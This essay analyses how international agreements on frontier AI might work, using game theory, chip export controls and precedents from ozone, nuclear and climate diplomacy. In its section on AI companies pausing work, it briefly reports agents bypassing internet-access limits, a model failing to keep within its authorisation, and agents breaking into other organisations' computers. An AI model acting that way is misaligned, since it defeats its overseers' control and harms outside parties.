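India later gained access to nuclear trade without giving up its weapons or joining the treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule on inspections at the request of the United States, which wanted a closer partnership with India. India did place its civilian reactors under inspection. Other countries could reasonably conclude that exclusion does not last if the excluded country is important enough.

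### Who controls AI chips

The supply of advanced AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of CFCs or reactors ever was. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on lithography machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all the fast memory that these chips need. A handful of governments could therefore cut off almost any country's supply of advanced AI chips.

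The United States began using this position against China in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands later added their own limits on equipment. American policy on the chips has changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July reversed the decision. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

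Excluding China costs the United States relatively little in lost sales. China accounted for about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and other customers were waiting for chips. Chinese retaliation does more harm. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets for cars, weapons and many other products. When it began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop production. It announced much wider controls that October. After Trump and Xi met a few weeks later, China suspended the wider controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands more companies. China's threat had made American controls less credible, as Barrett and Dannenberg's objection to climate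 clubs would suggest.

### A lead to keep or a reward to offer

China cannot regain access to American chips by limiting its own AI development, so the US controls lack the feature that made the ozone trade penalties work. Suppose access to chips is worth 5 to China and accepting limits on frontier training would lower its payoff by 3. If the United States offers chips in return for the limits, China gains 2 by accepting. If the United States withholds chips whatever China does, China loses 3 by accepting. The H200 arrangement made access conditional on a payment to the US Treasury and required nothing of Chinese developers on safety.

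These controls may still serve their purpose of keeping the United States ahead, and some analysts think a longer lead would give American companies time to be more careful. But the controls give the other side no reason to stop racing.

"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, comes much closer to the ozone model. As Hatz describes it, member states would regulate their own frontier AI to reduce its risks, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. O'Keefe modelled it on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology. A country without its own chip industry would have good reason to join, much as smaller importers of CFCs did. Hatz reports the criticism that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between its members and other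 countries, as critics also say of the nuclear regime.

The proposal is much harder to make work for China. If members sold it chips, they would shorten their own lead, and China could use the chips to break the agreement. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol gained access to goods they had promised to phase out, whereas a country that joined O'Keefe's club would gain more of the main ingredient of the technology it had promised to limit, as India did when it received its reactor. Members could reduce this danger by renting out chips in data centres on their own territory, because they could cut off access as soon as they discovered a violation. If the United States restricted Chinese customers from renting chips this way, this offer would be harder to make.

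Stafford and Trager model another possible reward, shared knowledge, in a race between a leader and a laggard. The laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research in exchange for some of the leader's other discoveries. They argue that this bargain can work where money would not. A laggard paid in one lump sum could keep the money and go on racing. If the leader promised regular payments instead, it would stop paying once the laggard could no longer compete, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep sharing.

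In the model, a leader can persuade a distant laggard not to compete if ordinary AI advances are worth little. If those advances are valuable and winning matters a great deal, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Using export controls to widen a lead may therefore make this kind of deal harder to reach. But the leader would have to accept a rival that stayed close behind, which an American government is unlikely to do if it thinks a small lead could decide a war.

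### Whether controls speed up China's own supply

A supply control weakens as the excluded country learns to make the product itself. In the example above, suppose Chinese chips come to provide 3 of the 5 units of benefit. China would then get 3 units without joining but only 2 if it joined and accepted the limits, so it would stay out.

In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped to develop the American bomb. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

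China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the American controls, and set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, so the controls cannot explain all of its later progress. But they did change which chips Chinese companies bought. These companies had preferred Nvidia's products and bought few domestic ones. When they could no longer rely on American supply, some turned to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. In 2024 the government added a third round to the fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025 officials told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. They also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 even after the United States had allowed its sale, so an American threat to withhold the H20 would have little force.

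Dugoua found that the prospect of restrictions also spurred research into CFC substitutes, which helped the treaty. With AI chips, research into substitutes instead helps the excluded country do without the members' chips.

The evidence on output is less favourable to China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of what Nvidia sold. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Chinese manufacturers lack ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines and have struggled to obtain enough fast memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet produced working chips.

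A ban on selling chips to China probably creates customers for Chinese manufacturers, while a ban on selling chipmaking equipment limits how much those manufacturers can produce. The United States could sell chips and withhold the equipment, which would keep China dependent for longer and preserve American bargaining power. But China could use the chips to train better models in the meantime. A government that cares most about its present lead will therefore prefer to ban both, even if this weakens its bargaining position later.

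China would also have to believe that a promised supply of chips would last. After the reversals of 2025, its planners have good reason to keep building their own chip industry even if the United States offers them chips in return for restraint.

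## How many must agree and what industry wants

A limit on AI is easier to negotiate if only a few governments and companies can build the most capable systems. It also helps if those companies want the limit, or at least expect to do well under it. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest eventually supported a ban.

### Why fewer players help

With only two players, each knows that its conduct will affect what the other does next. If only two countries make a gas and one finds more in the air than it released, it knows the other is responsible. It can also retaliate without hurting anyone else.

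Oye explains how these advantages fade as numbers grow. Two governments had to settle the Cuban missile crisis, whereas in the crisis of 1914 it was far harder to work out whose interests an agreement had to satisfy. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that is too short-sighted, or too weak at home, to keep its word. If each party is 95 per cent likely to comply and the agreement fails if any of them does not, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with two parties, 77 per cent with five and 36 per cent with twenty.

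Punishing a cheat is also harder in a larger group. If any one of twenty prisoners can get the rest convicted by confessing, a prisoner who confesses in revenge also harms those who kept silent. Axelrod and Keohane (1985) add in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* that even when group members can identify a cheat, none of them may want to take on the burden of punishing it.

Governments can reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on what counts as cheating. During the Cold War, Japan and the NATO countries used a committee called CoCom to list the goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union, so nobody needed to retaliate over sales of other goods. Governments can also make a deal within a smaller group, though the gains are usually smaller. This works for trade, because two countries that open their markets to each other benefit even if others stay closed, but not for an embargo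 that a single outside supplier can defeat. A limit on frontier AI is closer to the embargo, because one dangerous system could harm even the countries that kept to the limit.

### What a third power adds

In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare (2021) models three states that each choose whether to arm. A state that does not arm gives up 1 unit and creates 2 units of benefits, such as lower tension and a smaller risk of war, which all three share equally.

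| Number of states that restrain themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each state that arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Each state does better by arming whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If one state arms, the other two would still gain 1/3 each by both holding back, but either could get 2/3 by arming while the other holds back. Those two therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

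Two of the three states gain from restraint only if the benefit that each creates by holding back is more than 1.5 times its cost. If the benefit falls from 2 to 1.2, two states that hold back while the third arms lose 0.2 each. All three would still gain 0.2 each if they agreed to hold back, but no pair would gain by starting without the third.

When a pair can start, it may be able to pay the third state to join. In the table, the total payoff rises from 2 to 3 when the last state stops arming. The first two could give that state 5/3, more than the 4/3 it gets by arming, and keep 2/3 each, double what they had. Zagare takes this argument from the political scientist Norman Schofield. But the last state to join ends up with more than twice as much as each founder, so each state would rather wait for the other two to begin.

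Zagare compares this bargaining to the naval conferences between the world wars. At Washington in 1921, the United States and Britain both backed a proposal to fix American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan wanted 10:10:7. It accepted the lower share after the other two let it keep its newest battleship and promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases. At Geneva in 1927, the talks failed because the United States and Britain could not agree on what equality in cruisers meant. They settled that question in 1929, and Japan accepted limits on smaller warships in 1930. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaties.

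China's growing arsenal makes it harder for Washington and Moscow to start with a two-way agreement. China had fewer than 300 warheads when they signed New START in 2010, so each could limit its own forces without worrying much about China's. In December 2025 the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 600s and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. As that stockpile grows, the other two gain less from limiting only their own. Zagare thinks China was the main reason the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, because the treaty barred it from matching China's missiles in Asia. The Trump administration then proposed a three-way agreement, but China refused to negotiate one. It had by far the smallest arsenal of the three and so had reason to fear a ratio like the one Japan came to reject.

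### How many players each problem had

| | States that matter most | Companies that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia, with almost nine tenths of all warheads | Contractors that work for governments |
| CFCs in the mid-1980s | The United States, western Europe and Japan | Fewer than half a dozen major producers |
| Greenhouse gases | China, the United States, India, the European Union and Russia, with almost 60 per cent of emissions | Fossil-fuel producers, and a vast number of companies that burn their products |
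| Frontier AI in 2026 | The United States and China | About five American companies and a similar number of Chinese ones |

In 1985 DuPont had half of the American CFC market and 27 per cent of the world market, according to Smith (1998). Only 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but as Andersen and colleagues point out, they included almost all the countries that made CFCs or used them heavily. The users ranged from electronics manufacturers to small refrigerator repair shops, and no treaty could have supervised them all. By limiting production, governments could restrict the supply to all these users while regulating only a few chemical companies.

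Climate negotiators have no such short list. Fossil-fuel production comes closest. InfluenceMap, a think tank, traced half of the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and cement released in 2023 to 36 companies. But several of the largest, such as Saudi Aramco and Coal India, belong to governments that depend on their revenue or their fuel.

Frontier AI resembles CFC production in this respect, because two governments could bind nearly all the companies that train the most capable models. Training such a model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips. Dasdan lists low barriers to entry among the reasons AI should be harder to control than nuclear weapons, but barriers are low for running a model somebody else has published, not for training one at the frontier.

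The number of players grows quickly once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough chips can then run this "open-weight" model, and nobody can recall it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index in September 2026. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest of the open-weight models in its comparison, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). A gap in index points can't be converted directly into time, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. If the lag is still that short, governments that want to keep a dangerous ability from spreading widely have to act before or very soon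 after the first company develops it.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont led the opposition to CFC limits for more than a decade. According to *Du Pont*, a campaigners' case study, its chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975. The company promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. In September 1986 it backed a worldwide cap on production, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

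DuPont said it changed its position because of the science, and the timing in 1988 supports this. Early in March its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Then an international panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3 per cent since 1969 over populated parts of the United States and Europe. DuPont reversed its position within about ten days, according to the Los Angeles Times. The market for substitutes can hardly have changed in those three weeks, so profit does not explain the timing.

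Fear of lawsuits may also have played a part. Three senators had just reminded DuPont of its old promise, and if it had kept selling CFCs after its own scientist helped establish the damage, people with skin cancer would have had a stronger case against the company.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had made its key decision in 1986 and expected to profit from it. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans had left the industry with too many factories, and inflation-adjusted prices had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with few competitors able to make them. A worldwide cap on CFCs would give customers a reason to pay that. DuPont also faced the threat of a stricter American law that would not have bound its foreign rivals. It supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain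 no advantage.

European producers read the same scientific papers but had more to lose, because they had kept their spray-can customers. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). If science alone had moved the industry, the companies should have changed position at about the same time.

DuPont's later positions also changed with the products it had to sell. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC use by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign database of industry claims. It resisted limits on HCFCs, which it hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs. A year later, when more of its substitutes were close to market, it urged the EPA to end CFC production sooner.

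The two accounts are compatible. New evidence probably determined when DuPont acted, and the prospect of a better business made it willing to act on it. DuPont also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its sales. Its spending suggests that it was waiting for governments to create the market. Smith found that until 1988 DuPont spent less than half as much on substitutes, relative to sales, as on research across the company. It committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

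Companies that expect a profit may not earn one. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without DuPont's new chemicals. Congress taxed the extra profit from selling the remaining CFCs as they became scarce, and it limited HCFCs.

### Oil companies and weapons contractors

Smith likens DuPont before 1986 to the oil companies of the 1990s, which also disputed the science. Few of them have followed DuPont's later course. They sell mostly oil and gas, and being good at drilling gives a company no special advantage in making solar panels. BP promised to move "beyond petroleum" in 2000, but in February 2025 it cut its planned spending on clean energy by more than $5 billion a year and raised its spending on oil and gas. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would meet more resistance than ozone policy. The cost of the CFC ban was spread thinly across users,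 whereas the cost of climate policy falls heavily on a few industries. This concentration of costs is also part of Aklin and Mildenberger's case for treating climate policy as a domestic conflict.

Weapons contractors lose orders when governments agree to limits, but they depend on those governments for their income. A government can compensate them with work on a permitted weapon, much as American presidents won over military leaders. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the Minuteman missile's replacement, which Northrop Grumman is building, would cost about $141 billion. A contractor with an order of that size has little reason to want deep cuts in land-based missiles.

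### AI companies and a slower pace

Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the oil companies in that frontier models are nearly their whole business. Yet some of the strongest calls for restraint in 2026 came from inside AI companies. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, supporting common limits. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

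Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

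Companies also paused some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In late September OpenAI halted other training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the release of its next model, which in tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ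 reports* (2026).

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without waiting for its rivals, but they are weaker evidence that companies want common limits. The companies that paused had reason to stop whatever anyone else did, because their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced a new flagship model in the same fortnight as OpenAI's second pause. Both companies had presumably trained those models earlier, so the launches do not show how they would have answered a request to stop together.

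In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that would pause only if it could do so without falling behind might be in an assurance game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In either case, a limit that also bound its rivals would remove its stated reason for continuing.

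### Whether the leaders would gain from limits

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules because rules would protect them from competition. A freeze would preserve current market positions. Safety requirements can have a similar effect, because much of their cost does not depend on a company's size. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Restrictions on open-weight models would also remove cheap competitors to the models Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

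The companies' positions partly fit this suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI made the top-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index in September, and both called for restraint. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety rules three days before Amodei's essay appeared. Meta, which was behind them and had released an open-weight model in August, saw no need for a general slowdown. Musk's support fits less well. However, a limit that stopped only the leaders would help xAI catch up, and a post on social media doesn't commit him to anything.

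CFC limits protected the ozone layer despite DuPont's commercial motives, so the leaders' proposals could be right even if they are self-interested. But a company's interests can distort the details of the rules. Falkner describes how the British company ICI concentrated on HFCs, while DuPont and Atochem also invested in HCFCs. European governments other than France then pressed for an early end to HCFCs and the United States resisted, which nearly reversed their roles in the original negotiations. AI companies might similarly favour the safety tests their own models pass most easily.

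A company that mainly wants safety should accept a limit that stops its own next model. Its lobbying should match its public statements, and its position should not change when it gains or loses the lead. A company that mainly wants protection from competitors would prefer a limit just above what it has already built, which would restrict only the competitors behind it.

The companies could go further by signing a pledge to pause that took effect only once named rivals had also signed. Signatories would lose little if the rivals refused, but would be bound if the rivals signed. The ratification threshold in the Montreal Protocol worked in a similar way. American competition law may forbid rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, so the companies would probably need the government's permission. A company that wanted the agreement could publicly request that permission.

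The promise of outside evaluators offers an earlier test of the company's motives. If the company lets evaluators publish findings it dislikes and delays a profitable release because of them, it will have made a sacrifice that a firm seeking only protection from competitors would avoid.

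## Scientific discoveries that changed the perceived payoffs

The scientific report that came just before DuPont's reversal in March 1988 also helped persuade governments to tighten the Montreal Protocol. Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, and research can change those beliefs even when the danger itself stays the same, as it did with CFCs.

A discovery can change the perceived payoffs in three ways. It can convince governments that joint defection is worse than they thought, which lowers P. It can raise T, the payoff for defecting alone. Or it can make cheating easier to detect.

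In the earlier model of imperfect monitoring, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, restraint was worthwhile if each side had at least a 75 per cent chance of seeing correctly what the other had done. If research lowers P, the payoff when neither side shows restraint, from 2 to 1.5, the required chance falls to 67 per cent. If research instead raises T, the payoff from defecting while the other side shows restraint, from 4 to 5, the required chance rises to 80 per cent. Better instruments make the requirement easier to meet without changing it.

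Learning that joint defection is worse than expected does not always produce restraint. If the payoff for joint defection (P) falls but stays above the payoff for cooperating alone (S), the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round each side still does better by defecting. If P falls below S, the game becomes Chicken, and each side may hold out for the other to give way. Evidence that defecting alone is also harmful is more useful, because it lowers the payoff for defecting alone (T) as well.

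### Fission raised the prize

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a bomb might be possible.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish measurements of the neutrons released when uranium atoms split, so that Germany would not learn of them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris replied that the idea was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already heard about similar work. In April 1939 the group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

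The discovery of fission made having the bomb alone more tempting (T) and being without it frightening (S). In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that no shelter would protect a city against an atomic bomb, and that the best response to a German bomb would be to threaten to use one in return. American physicists agreed that year to stop publishing on fission, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on the subject had vanished from American journals, which prompted him to write to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

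### Fallout, earthquakes and the 1963 test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and one died that September. The test showed that a hydrogen bomb could harm people far outside the test area.

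India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month later. Over the next few years scientists traced fallout around the world. By 1961 researchers in St Louis had found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in children's milk teeth. Because a government's tests exposed its own citizens, these findings lowered its payoff from testing, whether or not other countries also tested.

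Research on detection was less encouraging, because it made cheating on a test ban look easier. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts agreed in Geneva that about 180 monitoring posts could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. Within months, new American tests indicated that underground explosions shook the ground less than the experts had assumed, so inspectors would confuse many more earthquakes with bombs. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavern might make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker.

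By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August they agreed to a treaty that did not ban underground tests. Tests in the atmosphere were much easier to detect. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949 by collecting dust on filters.

Fallout research helps explain what the treaty banned, and the limits of seismology help explain what it left out, but other factors also mattered. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments ten months earlier, and weapons designers on both sides wanted to keep testing somewhere. Seismologists could identify much smaller explosions by the 1980s, yet governments did not sign a ban on all tests until 1996, which suggests that detection was not the only obstacle. The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, and it has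 never taken effect.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. In their main case, a large nuclear war would cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C. If the calculations were right, a country that launched a surprise attack and suffered no retaliation might still starve. The finding therefore lowered the payoff from attacking, but it had less effect on the payoff from owning missiles, which governments valued mainly as a threat.

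The model left out the oceans, which store a lot of heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that three-dimensional models showed much milder cooling. More recent studies have renewed fears of worldwide famine, but researchers still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

In a February 1985 newspaper interview, Ronald Reagan compared nuclear winter to the effects of the volcanic eruption that had ruined the summer of 1816. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to act. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and Gorbachev was looking back on agreements he also had economic reasons to want. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the research supported its existing policies, including missile defence.

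The two governments' actions are better evidence. Sagan had suggested that using somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads might trigger nuclear winter. A government that believed him should have tried to get both arsenals below that level, but the INF Treaty left each side with more than ten times as many. The prospect of nuclear winter probably gave leaders another reason to make cuts they already wanted.

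### What scientists knew about ozone, and when

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

Forecasts of the damage rose and fell for a decade. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued CFC use would eventually destroy about 16.5 per cent of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. During these years, DuPont and its competitors had stopped looking for substitutes.

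| Finding | Date | What governments had agreed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's theory | June 1974 | Nothing; the American ban on most spray cans came in 1978 |
| Hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica | May 1985 | The Vienna Convention, two months earlier, which required no cuts |
| Flights that identified chlorine from CFCs as the cause | August to September 1987 | The Montreal Protocol, which they signed before the results came out |
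| Report on ozone trends | March 1988 | The 50 per cent cut, but not yet a complete phase-out |

Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey discovered the ozone hole with ground instruments at Halley Bay. Spring ozone there had fallen by about 40 per cent in roughly a decade, far more than any model had predicted. Scientists proposed several explanations besides CFCs, including changes in solar activity and air circulation. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole did not influence the Montreal talks because nobody could yet explain it. But it had alarmed the public, and the negotiators almost certainly knew that.

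Research flights in 1987 confirmed that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica. An aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole and measured ozone and chlorine monoxide, a compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. Wherever chlorine monoxide rose sharply, ozone fell. The clearest measurements came on 16 September, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

So governments agreed to halve CFC use based on a theory, uncertain forecasts and an unexplained hole. The proof came later, in time for the 1990 decision to phase out several CFCs altogether. It seems to have mattered more for this deeper cut, as one would expect if halving use was cheap. The 1988 report also found ozone losses over the countries where most CFC users lived, which made the danger more immediate to them.

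### Climate thresholds in the laboratory

Climate scientists have warned of tipping points, such as a level of warming beyond which a polar ice sheet would collapse. A known tipping point might turn climate cooperation into an assurance game.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 40 groups of ten students. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. The students announced proposals and non-binding pledges before they bought any chips.

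When players knew both the target, 150 chips per group, and the size of the loss if they missed it, eight of ten groups reached the target. When they knew the target but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached it. The other 20 groups knew only that the target was between 100 and 200 chips, and all of them failed. On average, these groups proposed to buy about 167 chips and bought fewer than 80.

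The difference comes from how much one more chip is worth to the student who buys it. If the target is exactly 150 and everyone else buys a fair share, a student who holds back one €1 chip causes the €15 loss. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays each student. The buyer spends €1 and gets back €0.20, while the group of ten gets back €2, so the students are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

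A narrower range makes each chip worth more. If the range is *r* chips wide, another chip is worth 15/*r* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 cost only when *r* is less than 15.8. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges above and below this width, with ten groups of ten students for each range.

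| Where the target could lie | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and do not count as a replication.

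The sudden change between the second and third rows makes climate science less useful as a tool of diplomacy. Research that narrows a wide range may not change anyone's behaviour unless the range becomes narrow enough to cross the point between those rows. Real estimates are wide. Barrett and Dannenberg cite one that places the danger point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, a range that carbon dioxide levels entered in the late 1980s.

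In these experiments, though, the uncertainty stayed the same throughout, whereas scientists may learn more as a tipping point approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) added an early warning in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Their 240 participants in Australia played a version of Milinski and colleagues' game in groups of six. Each participant started with $40, and the groups paid into a common fund over ten rounds. If a group missed its target, its members were now certain to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money.

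| What the players knew about the target | Average paid by each group | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | $101 | 42% |
| The same, then between $84 and $156 from round six | $109 | 38% |
| The same, then between $108 and $132 from round six | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning did not help. The more precise one raised payments in the second half of the game. The chance of success also rose, from 42 to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each condition this increase was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the more precise warning reached the $132, or $22 a person, needed to rule out disaster. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster.

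Students playing for small sums are a poor guide to what governments would do when facing a catastrophe, and governments can spend years negotiating. Hurlstone and colleagues also point out that their starting range was far wider than the uncertainty about real climate targets. Still, both sets of experiments agree with Barrett's theory that knowing how bad a catastrophe would be matters less than knowing where it begins. But even an uncertain threshold can help. In another experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, groups contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

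### What one country loses from its own emissions

Research can change the climate game even if climate damage has no threshold. It could show that a country's own emissions harm it enough to make cutting them worthwhile, whatever other countries do. The EPA's figures suggested this was the case for the United States and CFCs.

Economists measure the worldwide harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide as the "social cost of carbon". A country's own share of that harm determines whether it gains by cutting alone. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage* describes a 2018 study that put the worldwide cost at about $417 a ton, of which India bore $86 and China $24. On those figures, China, the largest emitter, would ignore about 94 per cent of the damage it caused if it considered only itself.

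Most estimates of the economic damage from warming compare a country's output in its hotter and cooler years. They imply that 1°C of lasting warming lowers world output by 1 to 3 per cent. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that this method misses most of the harm because it leaves out anything that affects all countries at once. They looked instead at years when the whole planet was unexpectedly warm, which also brought more droughts, storms and extreme heat. They estimate that 1°C lowers world output by more than 20 per cent in the long run, and put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a ton.

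Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, then worked out what this would mean for two large economies acting alone.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to itself per ton, older method | $22 | $28 |
| Harm to itself per ton, new method | $226 | $216 |
| Share of its economy worth decarbonising alone, older method | 30% | 32% |
| Share of its economy worth decarbonising alone, new method | 86% | 84% |

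By their figures, decarbonising a 23 per cent share would be worthwhile even if climate change did no damage, because clean technology is already as cheap as the alternative. They had no comparable cost figures for Europe, so they used American ones for both.

Suppose cutting a ton costs $80, the average that Bilal and Känzig use in their earlier paper. By the older method, the United States loses $58 for each ton it cuts alone, although the world gains. That is a prisoner's dilemma if other large emitters are in the same position. By the new method, the United States gains $146 per ton, and the game is harmony. A small country suffers much less of the harm from its own emissions, so it still has a reason to free-ride even by the new estimate.

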